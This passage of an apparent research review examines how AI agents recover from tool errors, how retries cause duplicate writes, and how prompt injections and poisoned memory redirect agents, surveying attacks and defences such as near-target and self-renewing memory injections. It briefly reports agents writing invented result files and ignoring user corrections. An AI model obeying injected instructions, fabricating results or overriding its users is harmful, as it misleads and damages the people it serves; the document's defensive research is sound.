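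Li also found that general advice did little for strong models. Adding five sentences about reliability to the prompt raised the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 59% to 67% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, a weaker model, but the share stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol. The tasks normally ended with a one-sentence request to perform every action exactly once. Without that request, weaker models' duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% on faults that a check could resolve, while frontier models' rose from 4% to 7%.

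A reassuring message can make a capable agent less careful. In one of Li's tests, agents received a message that the harness would check before allowing an identical retry. But the harness, like the agents, could not detect requests still in progress. When a write was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help in 3% of runs with the message, compared with 12% without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

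### Does it matter where the advice appears?

Woo and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's leading models. The advice was one sentence matched to the kind of error. For a transient error, for example, the advice was that retrying the same call should work. A high score therefore shows that the model followed the advice, but not that it could have diagnosed the error itself.

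Most models needed some prompting to retry consistently. In the first experiment, which left the error in the tool result and gave no advice, five of six models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases.

One version of the intervention deleted the failed call and its error from the conversation and added a note about them to the user's earlier message. Most models responded well, but two Llama models kept calling tools when they should have stopped. After an unrecoverable error, Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with no intervention but only 2% with this version. It stopped in 100% of cases when the failed exchange was kept and the same note followed in a new user turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding an instruction not to call any tool again failed in all 60 cases.

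Across all models, keeping the failed exchange and adding a new turn beat deleting the exchange by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. This advantage seems to come mainly from two Llama models. Without them, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. Still, a harness that removes failed steps to tidy the context, or restores an earlier checkpoint, may also remove information the model needs to stop at the right time.

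In the experiments so far, the researchers knew each error's type. Woo and colleagues then built software that recognises errors from their wording and adds the advice in a new user turn. The software raised the pass rate on explicit errors in ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' set of tasks with broken tools, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient errors, where Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%.

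The software achieved this even though it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Another version, which was given the exact type of every planted fault, scored a further 16.8 points higher with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones. Real software would not always have that information, but the gap suggests that better diagnosis would help.

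The same software produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of tasks. The differences were −1.1 points for smaller models and +0.5 for larger ones. One likely reason is that the software classes a missing tool as ambiguous and gives no advice about it, though this was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery in Kraishan's own runs. Loud/Quiet also scores the final state of a long task, which one better step may not change.

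Advice can be useful even when the task is impossible. In 12 runs, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the software on, the agent reported the problem every time and wrote no result file. With it off, the agent wrote a file of invented results in 5 of the 12 runs. This is encouraging, but the test used only six tasks and two models.

The advice for transient errors can cause duplicate writes, because it tells the model to expect a retry to succeed and the software does not check whether the call is safe to repeat. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled experiments and did not measure duplicate writes. They recommend limiting the retry advice to calls that only read data or that the service protects against duplication.

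### Can training teach recovery?

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on more than 50,000 examples, about 80% of which included a failure. To create the examples, they inserted failures into recorded tool-use tasks and had GPT-5 write the steps that an agent should take next. When a trained model encounters an error during a task, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and supplies the matching recovery action.

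On the paper's own tests, the recovery rate of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, rose after training from 23.75% to 89.86% (abstract) or 89.68% (results table). GPT-5 helped create the training data, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may have learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 scores highly.

Training accounts for only part of the gain. Without the stored failures to consult, the trained Gemma model recovered from 61.4% of failures. A comparison agent without the recovery training, which could often look up suitable actions in a prepared list, recovered from 76.34%. The other three models show the same pattern:

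| Model | No help | Training only | Prepared list only | Training and stored failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.75% | 61.4% | 76.34% | 89.68% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.68% | 73.3% | 81.74% | 94.67% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87% | 81.2% | 89.91% | 96.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.83% | 48.6% | 63.44% | 79.77% |

A model that can look up the right response in a list does better than one that has only practised recovering, and combining the two works best. However, the agent with the list also had a separate step for detecting errors, so the list may not explain all of the difference.

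There is less evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of failure. Vuddanti and colleagues report recovery rates for unseen errors, but these are the same, after rounding, as the rates in their main results, so it is hard to treat them as separate confirmation.

The training material's table of errors also includes the risky advice to retry after a timeout, on the grounds that timeouts are usually temporary. Retrying is sensible for a search, but it can make an agent send a payment twice. The tests simulate the tools' replies, and the recovery rate does not penalize duplicate writes.

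### Should the harness retry automatically?

A harness can repeat a failed call without involving the model. This works well when the error is transient and the harness can confirm that the call did not execute. In an earlier experiment by Gupta, one automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's successes on rate-limited tasks from 21 to 46 out of 48. Giving the model a neutral message and another turn also produced 46 successes. But the retry did little against forged verification results, because there was no error to trigger it. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 3 of 24 such runs with the retry rule and 23 of 24 with the neutral message.

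Broader retry rules can make results much worse. Li tested a common default in which software repeats a call up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit. The share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a write had succeeded but its reply was missing, the software sent it again before reporting any error to the model. A narrower rule caused no such drop. It retried only after rate limits and "service unavailable" errors, which in these tests meant that the write had not executed.

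*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that classifies each failure, picks a matching action and checks the result. It retries after a timeout, repairs a badly formed call, and fetches new data when the old data is stale. It also limits the number of attempts to prevent endless loops.

The test used 100 simulated tasks and no live model. The harness completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried and 93.8% for one that started again with a new plan. Its advantage was largest when each harness had only one attempt at recovery. It then completed 94.0% of runs, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for starting again with a new plan. With five attempts, all three completed at least 99%. Choosing the right response therefore matters most when attempts are scarce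 or expensive.

Much of the gain depended on classifying the failure. When Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed the classifier, the success rate in runs where faults were possible fell from 99.3% to 95.7%. The checker helped with silent failures, in which tools return plausible but wrong results. The harness with a checker returned none of these wrong results, while the versions without one returned a wrong answer in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. But the researchers designed the faults, the recovery rules and the checker for the same simulated environment, where the correct answers were known. Real tools will fail in ways the rules do not anticipate.

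The test with a live model provides little evidence about which harness is better, because every method completed all 30 of its runs. In a separate comparison, the checker raised the success rate from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30. Suresh Babu and Agrawal warn that purchases, account changes and other actions that are hard to undo need stronger checks, and possibly a person's approval, before any retry.

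### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up these results and conclude that training works best. But each study measures something different.

| Study | Result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 8.33 points lower with advice | Tasks completed with every required step, including runs with no fault and runs where completion was impossible |
| Woo and colleagues | 14.2 points higher with advice | ToolMaze runs passed after an explicit error |
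| Vuddanti and colleagues | 23.75% to 89.68% | Failures from which the agent recovered, as graded by GPT-5 |
| Suresh Babu and Agrawal | 94.5% to 98.8% | Simulated tasks completed, including runs with no fault |
| Li | 72% to 50% with automatic retries | Tasks with a planted fault completed without any duplicate |

A harness with no recovery at all completed 70.1% of the simulated tasks behind the 98.8% figure, because most runs never met a fault. By contrast, an agent that never recovered from a fault would score zero on Vuddanti and colleagues' measure. In Woo and colleagues' ToolMaze results, a pass after a permanent fault means only that the model stopped correctly.

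The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Training and stored failures removed 86% of Gemma's unrecovered failures. The self-healing harness removed 78% of the failures left by simple retries and 96% of those left by a harness with no recovery, so either method can look better depending on the baseline chosen.

To rank the methods fairly, researchers would have to test them all with the same models, tasks, faults and scoring. They would also need to record what happened in the outside world. Otherwise, an agent that responds to a timeout by paying an invoice twice could count as having recovered.

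## What happens to the user's task when an agent reads injected instructions?

Agents often finish the user's task after reading an injected instruction, and some do what the attacker wants as well. The best defences stop nearly all standard attacks while still letting agents finish most user tasks, but others stop attacks mainly by keeping agents from finishing their tasks. Even strong models from 2026 sometimes follow injections that ask for only a small change to what the user wanted.

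### Four outcomes and two scores

Most of this research uses AgentDojo, the simulated environment with email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The 2024 version by Debenedetti and colleagues combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and a later version has 949. The injected text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the environment for changes, such as whether an email was sent or money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the attackers' goals to the agent as ordinary requests. Without this comparison, an agent can look secure when it is only too weak to do what the attacker asks.

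In the earlier example, an assistant is booking a meeting when it reads an injected instruction to forward a price list. The run can end in four ways.

| | Meeting booked | Meeting not booked |
|---|---|---|
| **Price list not sent** | Ignored the injection and finished | Ignored it and stopped |
| **Price list sent** | Obeyed and finished | Obeyed and abandoned the task |

Instead of these four shares, researchers usually publish two rates, the attack success rate (*A*) and utility under attack (*U*). Under Debenedetti and colleagues' strict definition, a finished task counts towards *U* only if the attack failed. *U* is then the share of runs that ignored the injection and finished the task, and 1 − *A* − *U* is the share that ignored it and stopped without finishing. *A* combines the runs that obeyed the injection and finished the user's task with those that obeyed it and stopped without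 finishing.

Many later papers count every finished task, whether or not the attack also succeeded. In that case the two rates overlap, and they only set limits on *C*, the share of runs in which the agent obeyed and finished:

max(0, *A* + *U* − 1) ≤ *C* ≤ min(*A*, *U*).

If attacks succeed in 60% of runs and agents finish the user's task in 70%, both must happen in at least 30% of runs. The share of runs in which the attack fails and the agent doesn't finish the task is 1 − *A* − *U* + *C*, where *A* is the share with a successful attack, *U* is the share with a finished task, and *C* is the share with both.

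*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on simple language tasks with the attack placed in the user's own message. When the attack just added a second task, it succeeded in 97% of runs, and GPT-4o completed 96.25% of the original tasks, so it did both in at least 93.25% of runs. Another attack combined several tricks, including a false sign that the original task was already complete. It succeeded in 88.26% of runs, and GPT-4o completed none of the original tasks. Although the two attacks had similar success rates, a user would probably notice nothing after the first but would get no answer after the second.

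Other benchmarks separate the outcomes less well. InjecAgent tests mostly single steps and records only whether the agent followed the injection, so it cannot show what happened to the user's task. AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life, scores both security and task completion. Its documents also contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow, so an agent that ignores every instruction in them will fail.

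*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports both attack success and utility but leaves unclear how the attacked runs ended. The study tested nine small, older open-weight models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its own set of attacks. The attacks succeeded in 81.94% to 100% of runs, and the models' utility ranged from 25% to 62.5%. Every utility figure is a multiple of one sixteenth, and the study had 16 user tasks and 576 attacked runs, so the utility figures probably come from one run of each task.

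Even all four shares would leave some ambiguity. A check of the final state cannot distinguish an agent that refused to continue, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the *Conartist* tests, from one that tried to finish the task and failed. If an agent tries to obey the attacker but fails, the check also counts it as having ignored the injection.

### Removing the injected text

One way to restore the task is to delete the injection and work from the remaining text. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps, starting from text that a detector has already flagged.

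The method first splits the text into segments wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next, then looks for segments that contain injected instructions. A detector examines groups of segments, because an instruction spread over several may look harmless in each one. The method finds the shortest opening stretch of text that looks contaminated, sets aside the last segment in it, and repeats the search until the remaining text looks clean.

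The third step looks for data that the attacker supplied along with the instruction, such as a fake review. This text may contain no instruction for a detector to find. The method therefore uses a small language model to test whether the text following each injected instruction fits with what comes after that text. Finally, it deletes the injected instructions and data it has found, and the original model performs the user's task on the remaining text.

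On seven language tasks, such as summarising and spotting spam, the model kept 85% to 100% of its normal performance when given the recovered text. Results were more mixed on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed, no attack | Completed, attacked | Completed, text removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 81% | 80% | 81% | 65% | 0% |
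| Travel | 65% | 37% | 63% | 54% | 6% |
| Slack | 90% | 62% | 71% | 92% | 5% |
| Workspace | 68% | 30% | 63% | 23% | 6% |

The attacks barely affected task completion in banking, although 65% of them succeeded. If both scores describe the same runs, the agent both obeyed the attacker and finished the user's task in at least 45% of them. Removing the injected text stopped the attacks, but there was almost no lost work to recover.

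In the workspace tasks, attacks succeeded 23% of the time, but the completion rate for users' tasks fell by 38 percentage points. On the same assumption, at least 47% of attacked runs completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, while 32% of runs without an attack failed. An injection can therefore disrupt the user's task even when the attack fails.

On the Slack tasks, which involve workplace chat, performance recovered to only about 80% of its normal level. The method found 73% of the injected text there, compared with at least 90% in the other three environments. The text it missed was rarely enough for the attack to succeed, but Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker recovery to it.

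They also designed eight attacks to defeat the method, for example by scattering the injection or reversing its parts. On the language tasks, at most 9% of these attacks succeeded after the removal step. However, that test assumed that a detector had already flagged the text, and an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the removal step.

Removing injected text helps little when the attacker doesn't need an instruction. For example, if the user asks whether a review is positive, the attacker can add a false complaint to it. The complaint is ordinary misinformation, and nothing in its wording marks it as foreign. Removing text also can't unsend an email, so an operator has to clean the text before the agent acts or find a way to undo the action.

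### Rejecting an action and asking for another

AgentVisor leaves the injected text where it is and checks what the agent tries to do. Before each tool call runs, a second model compares it with the system's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier steps. This auditor never sees the raw emails or web pages, so an injection in them cannot address it directly. (Stricter designs such as CaMeL fix the agent's plan from the user's request alone.)

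The auditor checks, in order, whether the assistant's role allows it to use the tool, whether the call serves a goal that follows from the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient of an email match what the user specified. If any check fails, the agent receives a message that gives the broken rule, the reason, the limits it must respect and the legitimate goal it should pursue. The agent then proposes one new call, which runs without a second audit.

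This is close to recovery as defined earlier. The injection has already changed the agent's planned action, but not yet anything outside the agent. Timing is important because hijacked agents usually comply immediately. In Zhu, Dong and colleagues' tests, the nine models did so in 88.75% to 100% of hijacked runs. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often recognise an injection when asked directly, yet still acted on injections while using tools.

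The table shows GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo under an attack that presents the injection as an important message. This was the most effective attack against GPT-4o without a defence.

| Defence | Completed, no attack | Completed, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.00% | 57.74% | 45.14% |
| Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | 90.00% | 58.15% | 17.61% |
| Mark untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 62.50% | 61.02% | 0.28% |
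| Stop when a classifier flags the text (DeBERTa) | 40.00% | 19.75% | 3.55% |
| Stop when a detector flags the run (MELON) | 82.50% | 35.42% | 1.04% |
| AgentVisor | 85.00% | 63.75% | 0.69% |

Spotlighting stopped slightly more of these attacks than AgentVisor did, but it reduced the agent's performance when there was no attack. MELON stopped slightly fewer than AgentVisor and left almost two thirds of attacked tasks unfinished.

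Ying and colleagues also tested a version that blocked bad calls without letting the agent try again. It completed 13.33% of attacked AgentDojo tasks, compared with 66.67% when the agent could try again. The undefended agent completed 57.74% under the most effective attack, so the user appears to lose more tasks to blocking alone than to the attack. Allowing two or three rounds of correction instead of one raised completion by less than two percentage points and left attack success unchanged, but increased running time by 45% and 90%, respectively.

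AgentVisor is less attractive when the attack is weak. An undisguised injected instruction succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in only 2.78% of runs. AgentVisor cut this to 1.69%, but task completion fell from 76.18% to 65.15%. Task completion fell less with GLM-4.7, a stronger agent model. Under the "important message" attack, it went from 88.67% to 87.07%, while attack success fell from 15.18% to 0.91%.

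### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the model to resist injections, which avoids a separate check at every step. Two papers from October 2026 describe training methods that aim to avoid the loss of ability that earlier methods often caused. The new methods differ mainly in what the model learns.

In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own mistakes. They take recordings of successful tool use, insert injections, and sample what the model would do next at each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a short piece of reasoning that restates the user's goal, points out the injection and explains why the correct action is better than the model's bad ones. The model learns to produce this reasoning followed by the correct action. The training set contains 3,698 recordings with 22,339 steps.

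| Model | Completed, no attack | Completed, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.84% | 23.08% | 7.59% |
| With Meta-SecAlign, an earlier trained defence | 23.71% | 19.07% | 0.95% |
| With self-reflection training | 37.11% | 29.08% | 1.26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.82% | 50.47% | 16.97% |
| With self-reflection training | 51.55% | 46.68% | 1.05% |

After the training, Llama completed more tasks and Qwen completed fewer. Llama's gain may have little to do with security, since the training also showed a weak model thousands of examples of competent tool use. Qwen3-8B started out better than Llama, and after training it completed nine fewer of the 97 tasks that involved no attack. The smaller Qwen3-4B completed seven fewer. These are all small models, and even the improved Llama completes less than 40% of its tasks.

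Llama's overall attack success rate of 7.59% also makes the undefended model look safer than it was. More than half of AgentDojo's test cases are workspace tasks, where it followed only 0.36% of injections. It followed 27.08% in banking and 23.81% in workplace chat.

The reasoning seems to provide much of the protection. When Wang and colleagues switched it off in the trained Qwen3-8B, attack success rose from 1.05% to 14.33%. They also trained an attacker model to revise its injections against each defence over 20 rounds. By the end, it succeeded against Llama in 98.5% of cases with no defence, 69.5% with Meta-SecAlign and 17.5% with self-reflection training. Versions of Qwen trained without the comparison of good and bad actions did no better than the undefended model. These tests used InjecAgent, so they don't measure how many user tasks the agent would still finish against such an attacker.

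*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that models trained by earlier methods to reject instructions in tool results may also reject useful ones. In one example, the user asked an agent to change a password and to finish without further help. The agent needed a verification code that it could look up with its tools. The undefended model looked up the code and finished, while the defended one stopped and asked the user for it.

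Their method teaches the model to behave as if the injection were not there. A frozen copy of the model invents practice tasks, solves them and writes injections for them. The copy being trained then sees the same conversations, some with injections and some without. At each position *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the probabilities that the frozen copy gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in the clean conversation, and *p*ᵢ the trainee's probabilities in the conversation it sees. Training minimises the sum over positions of

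*D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If this worked perfectly, the trained model would complete as many tasks under attack as the original completes without one. It would also keep all of the original's ordinary mistakes.

The table shows the AgentDojo results for Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The last column uses the limits derived above because Dhouib and colleagues count every finished task.

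| Defence | Completed, no attack | Completed, attacked | Attack success | Ignored the injection but did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 0% to 36.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 41.0% to 57.1% |
| SecAlign++, an earlier training method | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 24.1% to 25.2% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 18.5% to 19.5% |

The filter more than halved attack success, but left the user worse off than no defence. With RAISED, nearly all the remaining failures are runs in which the attack failed but the agent still did not finish the task. Most of these are probably unrelated to the injection, since the same model leaves 16.5% of tasks unfinished without an attack.

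The difference between the two training methods is larger on AgentDyn, where agents have to follow legitimate instructions in documents. Without an attack, Gemma completed 61.7% of tasks with no defense, 60.0% with RAISED and 45.6% with SecAlign++. This fits the explanation that earlier training makes models too likely to disregard tool results. But the loss depends on the model. With Nemotron 3 Nano, SecAlign++ did not reduce task completion on AgentDojo, and the model completed slightly more tasks under attack than with RAISED (47.7% against 46.4%), although more attacks succeeded (4.0% against 0.5%).

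Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, which do not adapt to the defence. Neither paper therefore shows what happens to the user's task when an attacker keeps adjusting the injection until it works.

### When an injection has spread between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that message one another. If one agent accepts an injected instruction, its messages can spread the effect to the others, and deleting the original text no longer removes that effect. Disconnecting every suspicious agent would stop the spread but also discard useful work.

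*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to repair the source of the contamination and redo only what depended on it. It builds a graph in which each node is one agent at one round of the conversation, and the links show which earlier states and messages fed into it. A quick scorer picks out suspicious responses. A small trained model then follows the links from those nodes, using the full record of messages, memory and tool results, to trace a likely path of contamination.

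Another model checks each node on this path and decides whether the trouble came from a message, a tool, memory or the agent itself. A harmful node with no harmful node before it counts as a source. PropGuard repairs each source according to its cause, for example by removing an instruction, cleaning a memory entry or fetching a tool result again. The affected agents then repeat their later steps in order, using the corrected information.

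Yan and colleagues tested this with agents based on GPT-4o mini after three rounds of conversation. The table gives results for a randomly connected group. "Compromised" is the attack success rate among individual agents, and "withstood" is the share of tasks in which the whole system resisted the attack.

| Attack | No defence: compromised / withstood | Cut out suspicious parts | Repair and replay |
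|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts | 45.3% / 55.0% | 22.7% / 76.7% | 18.3% / 83.3% |
| Altered tool results | 48.3% / 51.7% | 10.3% / 86.7% | 7.3% / 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% / 53.3% | 11.3% / 85.0% | 7.7% / 93.3% |

Repair did better than cutting in all three cases, by 6.6 to 10 percentage points on the system-wide measure. This supports the idea that later agents can still do useful work once they have correct information. The measure differs from AgentDojo's utility, though, because a system can withstand an attack without completing the user's task.

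Replay is also riskier outside a test, because repeating an agent's steps can duplicate a message or payment, just as a blind retry can.

### Injections that resemble the user's task

Most of the attacks so far involve an action that has little to do with the user's request, such as changing a password while the agent is paying a bill, which makes them easier to recognise. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what they call near-target injections, which keep most of the user's task but change one detail. An agent might schedule a payment for the wrong date, or send the right person slightly too much money.

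Gong and colleagues took the correct next action in an AgentDojo or AgentDyn task and had a language model propose altered versions of it, along with instructions that asked for them. Some of these target actions were harmful and others were merely incorrect. Human reviewers checked samples and agreed with the label for 98% of the incorrect actions and 92% of the harmful ones. Each agent then faced three fixed injections at each point in a task. The table shows the share of points on AgentDojo where at least one of the three succeeded.

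| Model | Unrelated goal | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

Most of these models date from 2026, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look almost equally secure when judged only on attacks with unrelated goals. Attacks with incorrect near-targets succeeded more than four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. On AgentDyn, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack with an unrelated goal, but at least one incorrect near-target succeeded at 16.5% of the points tested.

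The size of the gap is uncertain because success was measured differently for the two kinds of attack. An attack with an unrelated goal succeeded only if the final state of the environment showed that the goal had been met, whereas a near-target attack succeeded as soon as the agent made the matching tool call, even if the call failed or the agent later corrected it. The models also ran with little or no reasoning (none for GPT-5.6 Sol), and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can matter a great deal. But the same pattern appeared on language tasks, where one judge model scored the responses to all three kinds of attack.

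Meta-SecAlign is the most worrying case, because its developers trained it to resist injections. On the language tasks, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, while attacks with incorrect near-targets succeeded 36.7% of the time. The training seems to have taught it to reject instructions that look out of place more than instructions that come from the wrong source. There are no published results on these attacks for RAISED or self-reflection training.

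Near-target injections also make the four outcomes harder to tell apart. If the agent pays the right person on the wrong date, it has obeyed the attacker and almost finished the user's task. A benchmark that checks only for attacker goals unrelated to the user's task would record a failed attack and an unfinished task. It could also record a complete success when the agent does everything the user asked but discloses a private phone number. Gong and colleagues avoid these errors by checking for each specific change, but they do not report whether the agent completed the user's task.

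A defence like AgentVisor depends heavily on how precisely the user states the request. If the user names the recipient, amount and date, the auditor can compare them with the proposed payment. But in one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The agent has to find that amount in past transactions, one of which contains the injection. An auditor given only the request and a short summary of earlier steps may be unable to tell whether the proposed amount is right.

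## Why can corrupted memory outlast a correction?

When a user corrects an agent, the correction goes into the agent's context, but the corrupted memory entry is stored separately. Unless the agent, the harness or a person also changes or deletes that entry, it can return to the context during a later task and cause the same mistake again. To repair the memory, someone has to find the bad entry and everything the agent has since derived from it.

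### How a stored entry returns

Most memory systems follow the same cycle. After a conversation ends, the harness passes a record of it to the memory system, where a language model often picks out the facts, preferences and procedures worth keeping. In a step called consolidation, the system may rewrite these, merge them with older entries or link them to related ones. It then stores the result. When the user makes a new request, the harness searches the store and adds the relevant entries to the context. The record of the new task then goes through the same process.

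Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two equations. Let *M*ₜ be the memory after session *t*, *S*ₜ the record of that session, *x*ₜ the user's request and *c*ₜ the text retrieved for it. Then

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) and *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *S*ₜ),

where *ρ* is the search and *U* is the update. A correction made in session *t* is part of *S*ₜ, so it can reach later sessions only through *U*. If *U* only adds entries, the old entry stays in memory beside the correction, and a later search may return either, both or neither.

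Suppose a stored note gives the wrong bank account for a supplier. The user notices and supplies the right one, and the agent pays the invoice correctly. A month later, in a new conversation, the user asks the agent to pay the next invoice. If the memory system never stored the correction, or a memory search finds only the old note, the agent will probably use the wrong account.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues placed one injection in a tool result during the first session and then gave the agent ordinary tasks in later sessions. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems.

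| Memory system | Injection stored in some form | Retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's goal carried out in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every injection, but the agent acted on the injected entries in at most about a fifth of later tasks. Normal behavior on a few tasks after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the corrupted entry is gone. The search may not have returned the entry, or the agent may have read it without acting on it.

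### Do agents relapse after a correction?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrupted memory can outlast a correction in *From Storage to Steering*. They took 36 tools from each of two popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and paired each tool with another that did the same job but was labelled as risky. They then planted a memory entry that favoured the risky tool. After the agent had used that tool, the user told it to use safe tools instead, and the agent received further harmless tasks, such as drafting an email.

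The agents went back to the risky tools in 100% of trials. This happened with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both frameworks, and with Qwen 3.5 in LangChain, the only framework where the researchers tested it. The rate was 0% with no planted entry or with a harmless one. Xu and colleagues do not give the number of trials for this test. Many of their other rates are multiples of 1/36, which would fit one trial per tool.

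All the tasks ran in a single session, so the correction should still have been in the context when the agents relapsed. But the test made relapse likely. The planted entry looked like the user's long-term preference, and the prompt told agents to follow such preferences. The harness also added a note that the preference could take priority over default guidelines. The user's correction asked for safe tools but did not ask the agent to delete the old preference, and the entry stayed in storage throughout. The result shows that a correction in the conversation can fail while the bad entry remains, but not what would have happened if someone had deleted the entry. The three main models also date from 2025.

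The note about priority alone does not seem to explain the behaviour. In a related test without a correction, removing the note lowered the rate of risky tool use from 100% to 94.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 97.2% to 94.4% for Claude, and left Gemini at 100%. Adding 100 harmless entries to the memory also made little difference, with rates between 91.7% and 100%.

Xu and colleagues then stored the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and told the agent that the rules always take priority. With GPT-5 mini, risky tool use fell to 8.3% in LangChain and 5.6% in LlamaIndex. Claude's rate fell to 2.8% in LangChain but only to 58.3% in LlamaIndex, and Gemini still chose the risky tool in 63.9% of LangChain trials and 100% of LlamaIndex trials. In many failures, the agent had both the rule and the preference in its context and followed the preference.

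### How an injection lasts and spreads

An ordinary injection usually loses its effect when the task ends and the harness clears the context. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) studied injections designed to last longer by getting the agent to keep writing them into its memory. The experiments used two small, older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and two kinds of memory.

The first kind of memory keeps only the most recent text. Ordinary injections disappeared once it filled up, but the self-renewing ones remained in all of the 20 or so later rounds. The second kind stores entries in a database and retrieves those most relevant to the request. The self-renewing injections left about 240 copies there, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

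The database test favoured the attacker, because the agent first went through 300 rounds of tasks chosen to lead it to the malicious page. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but at most about 15% when it stored reflections or refined lessons. Yang, He and colleagues argue that this rate is still too high for these storage methods to count as a defence. They did not test corrections, but their results suggest that deleting one entry may achieve little when the memory holds hundreds of copies.

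In *MemoryDojo*, injections also spread even when they weren't designed to renew themselves. When an injection came back in a later session, the retrieved text included an entry created or altered after the original session in 18% to 40% of cases, depending on the memory system. For injections optimised against each system, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original entry would leave these later ones in place.

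Some injections fade as other memories compete with them. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in none of the later tasks with Letta and in 5.3% with Memora, the highest rate. Even so, 45.2% of Memora runs included at least one task in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

### How a remark gains the force of an instruction

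A memory entry can become harmful even if nobody wrote it as an instruction. Suppose a document mentions that a user lives in Seattle, and the memory system stores "The user lives in Seattle". The entry looks the same as one based on the user's own statement, so the agent may use it to update the user's profile. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. The claim may well be true, but the document had no authority to change the profile.

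They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference. In the other, the same claim came only from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They used these conversations to test seven ways of writing memories, five adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

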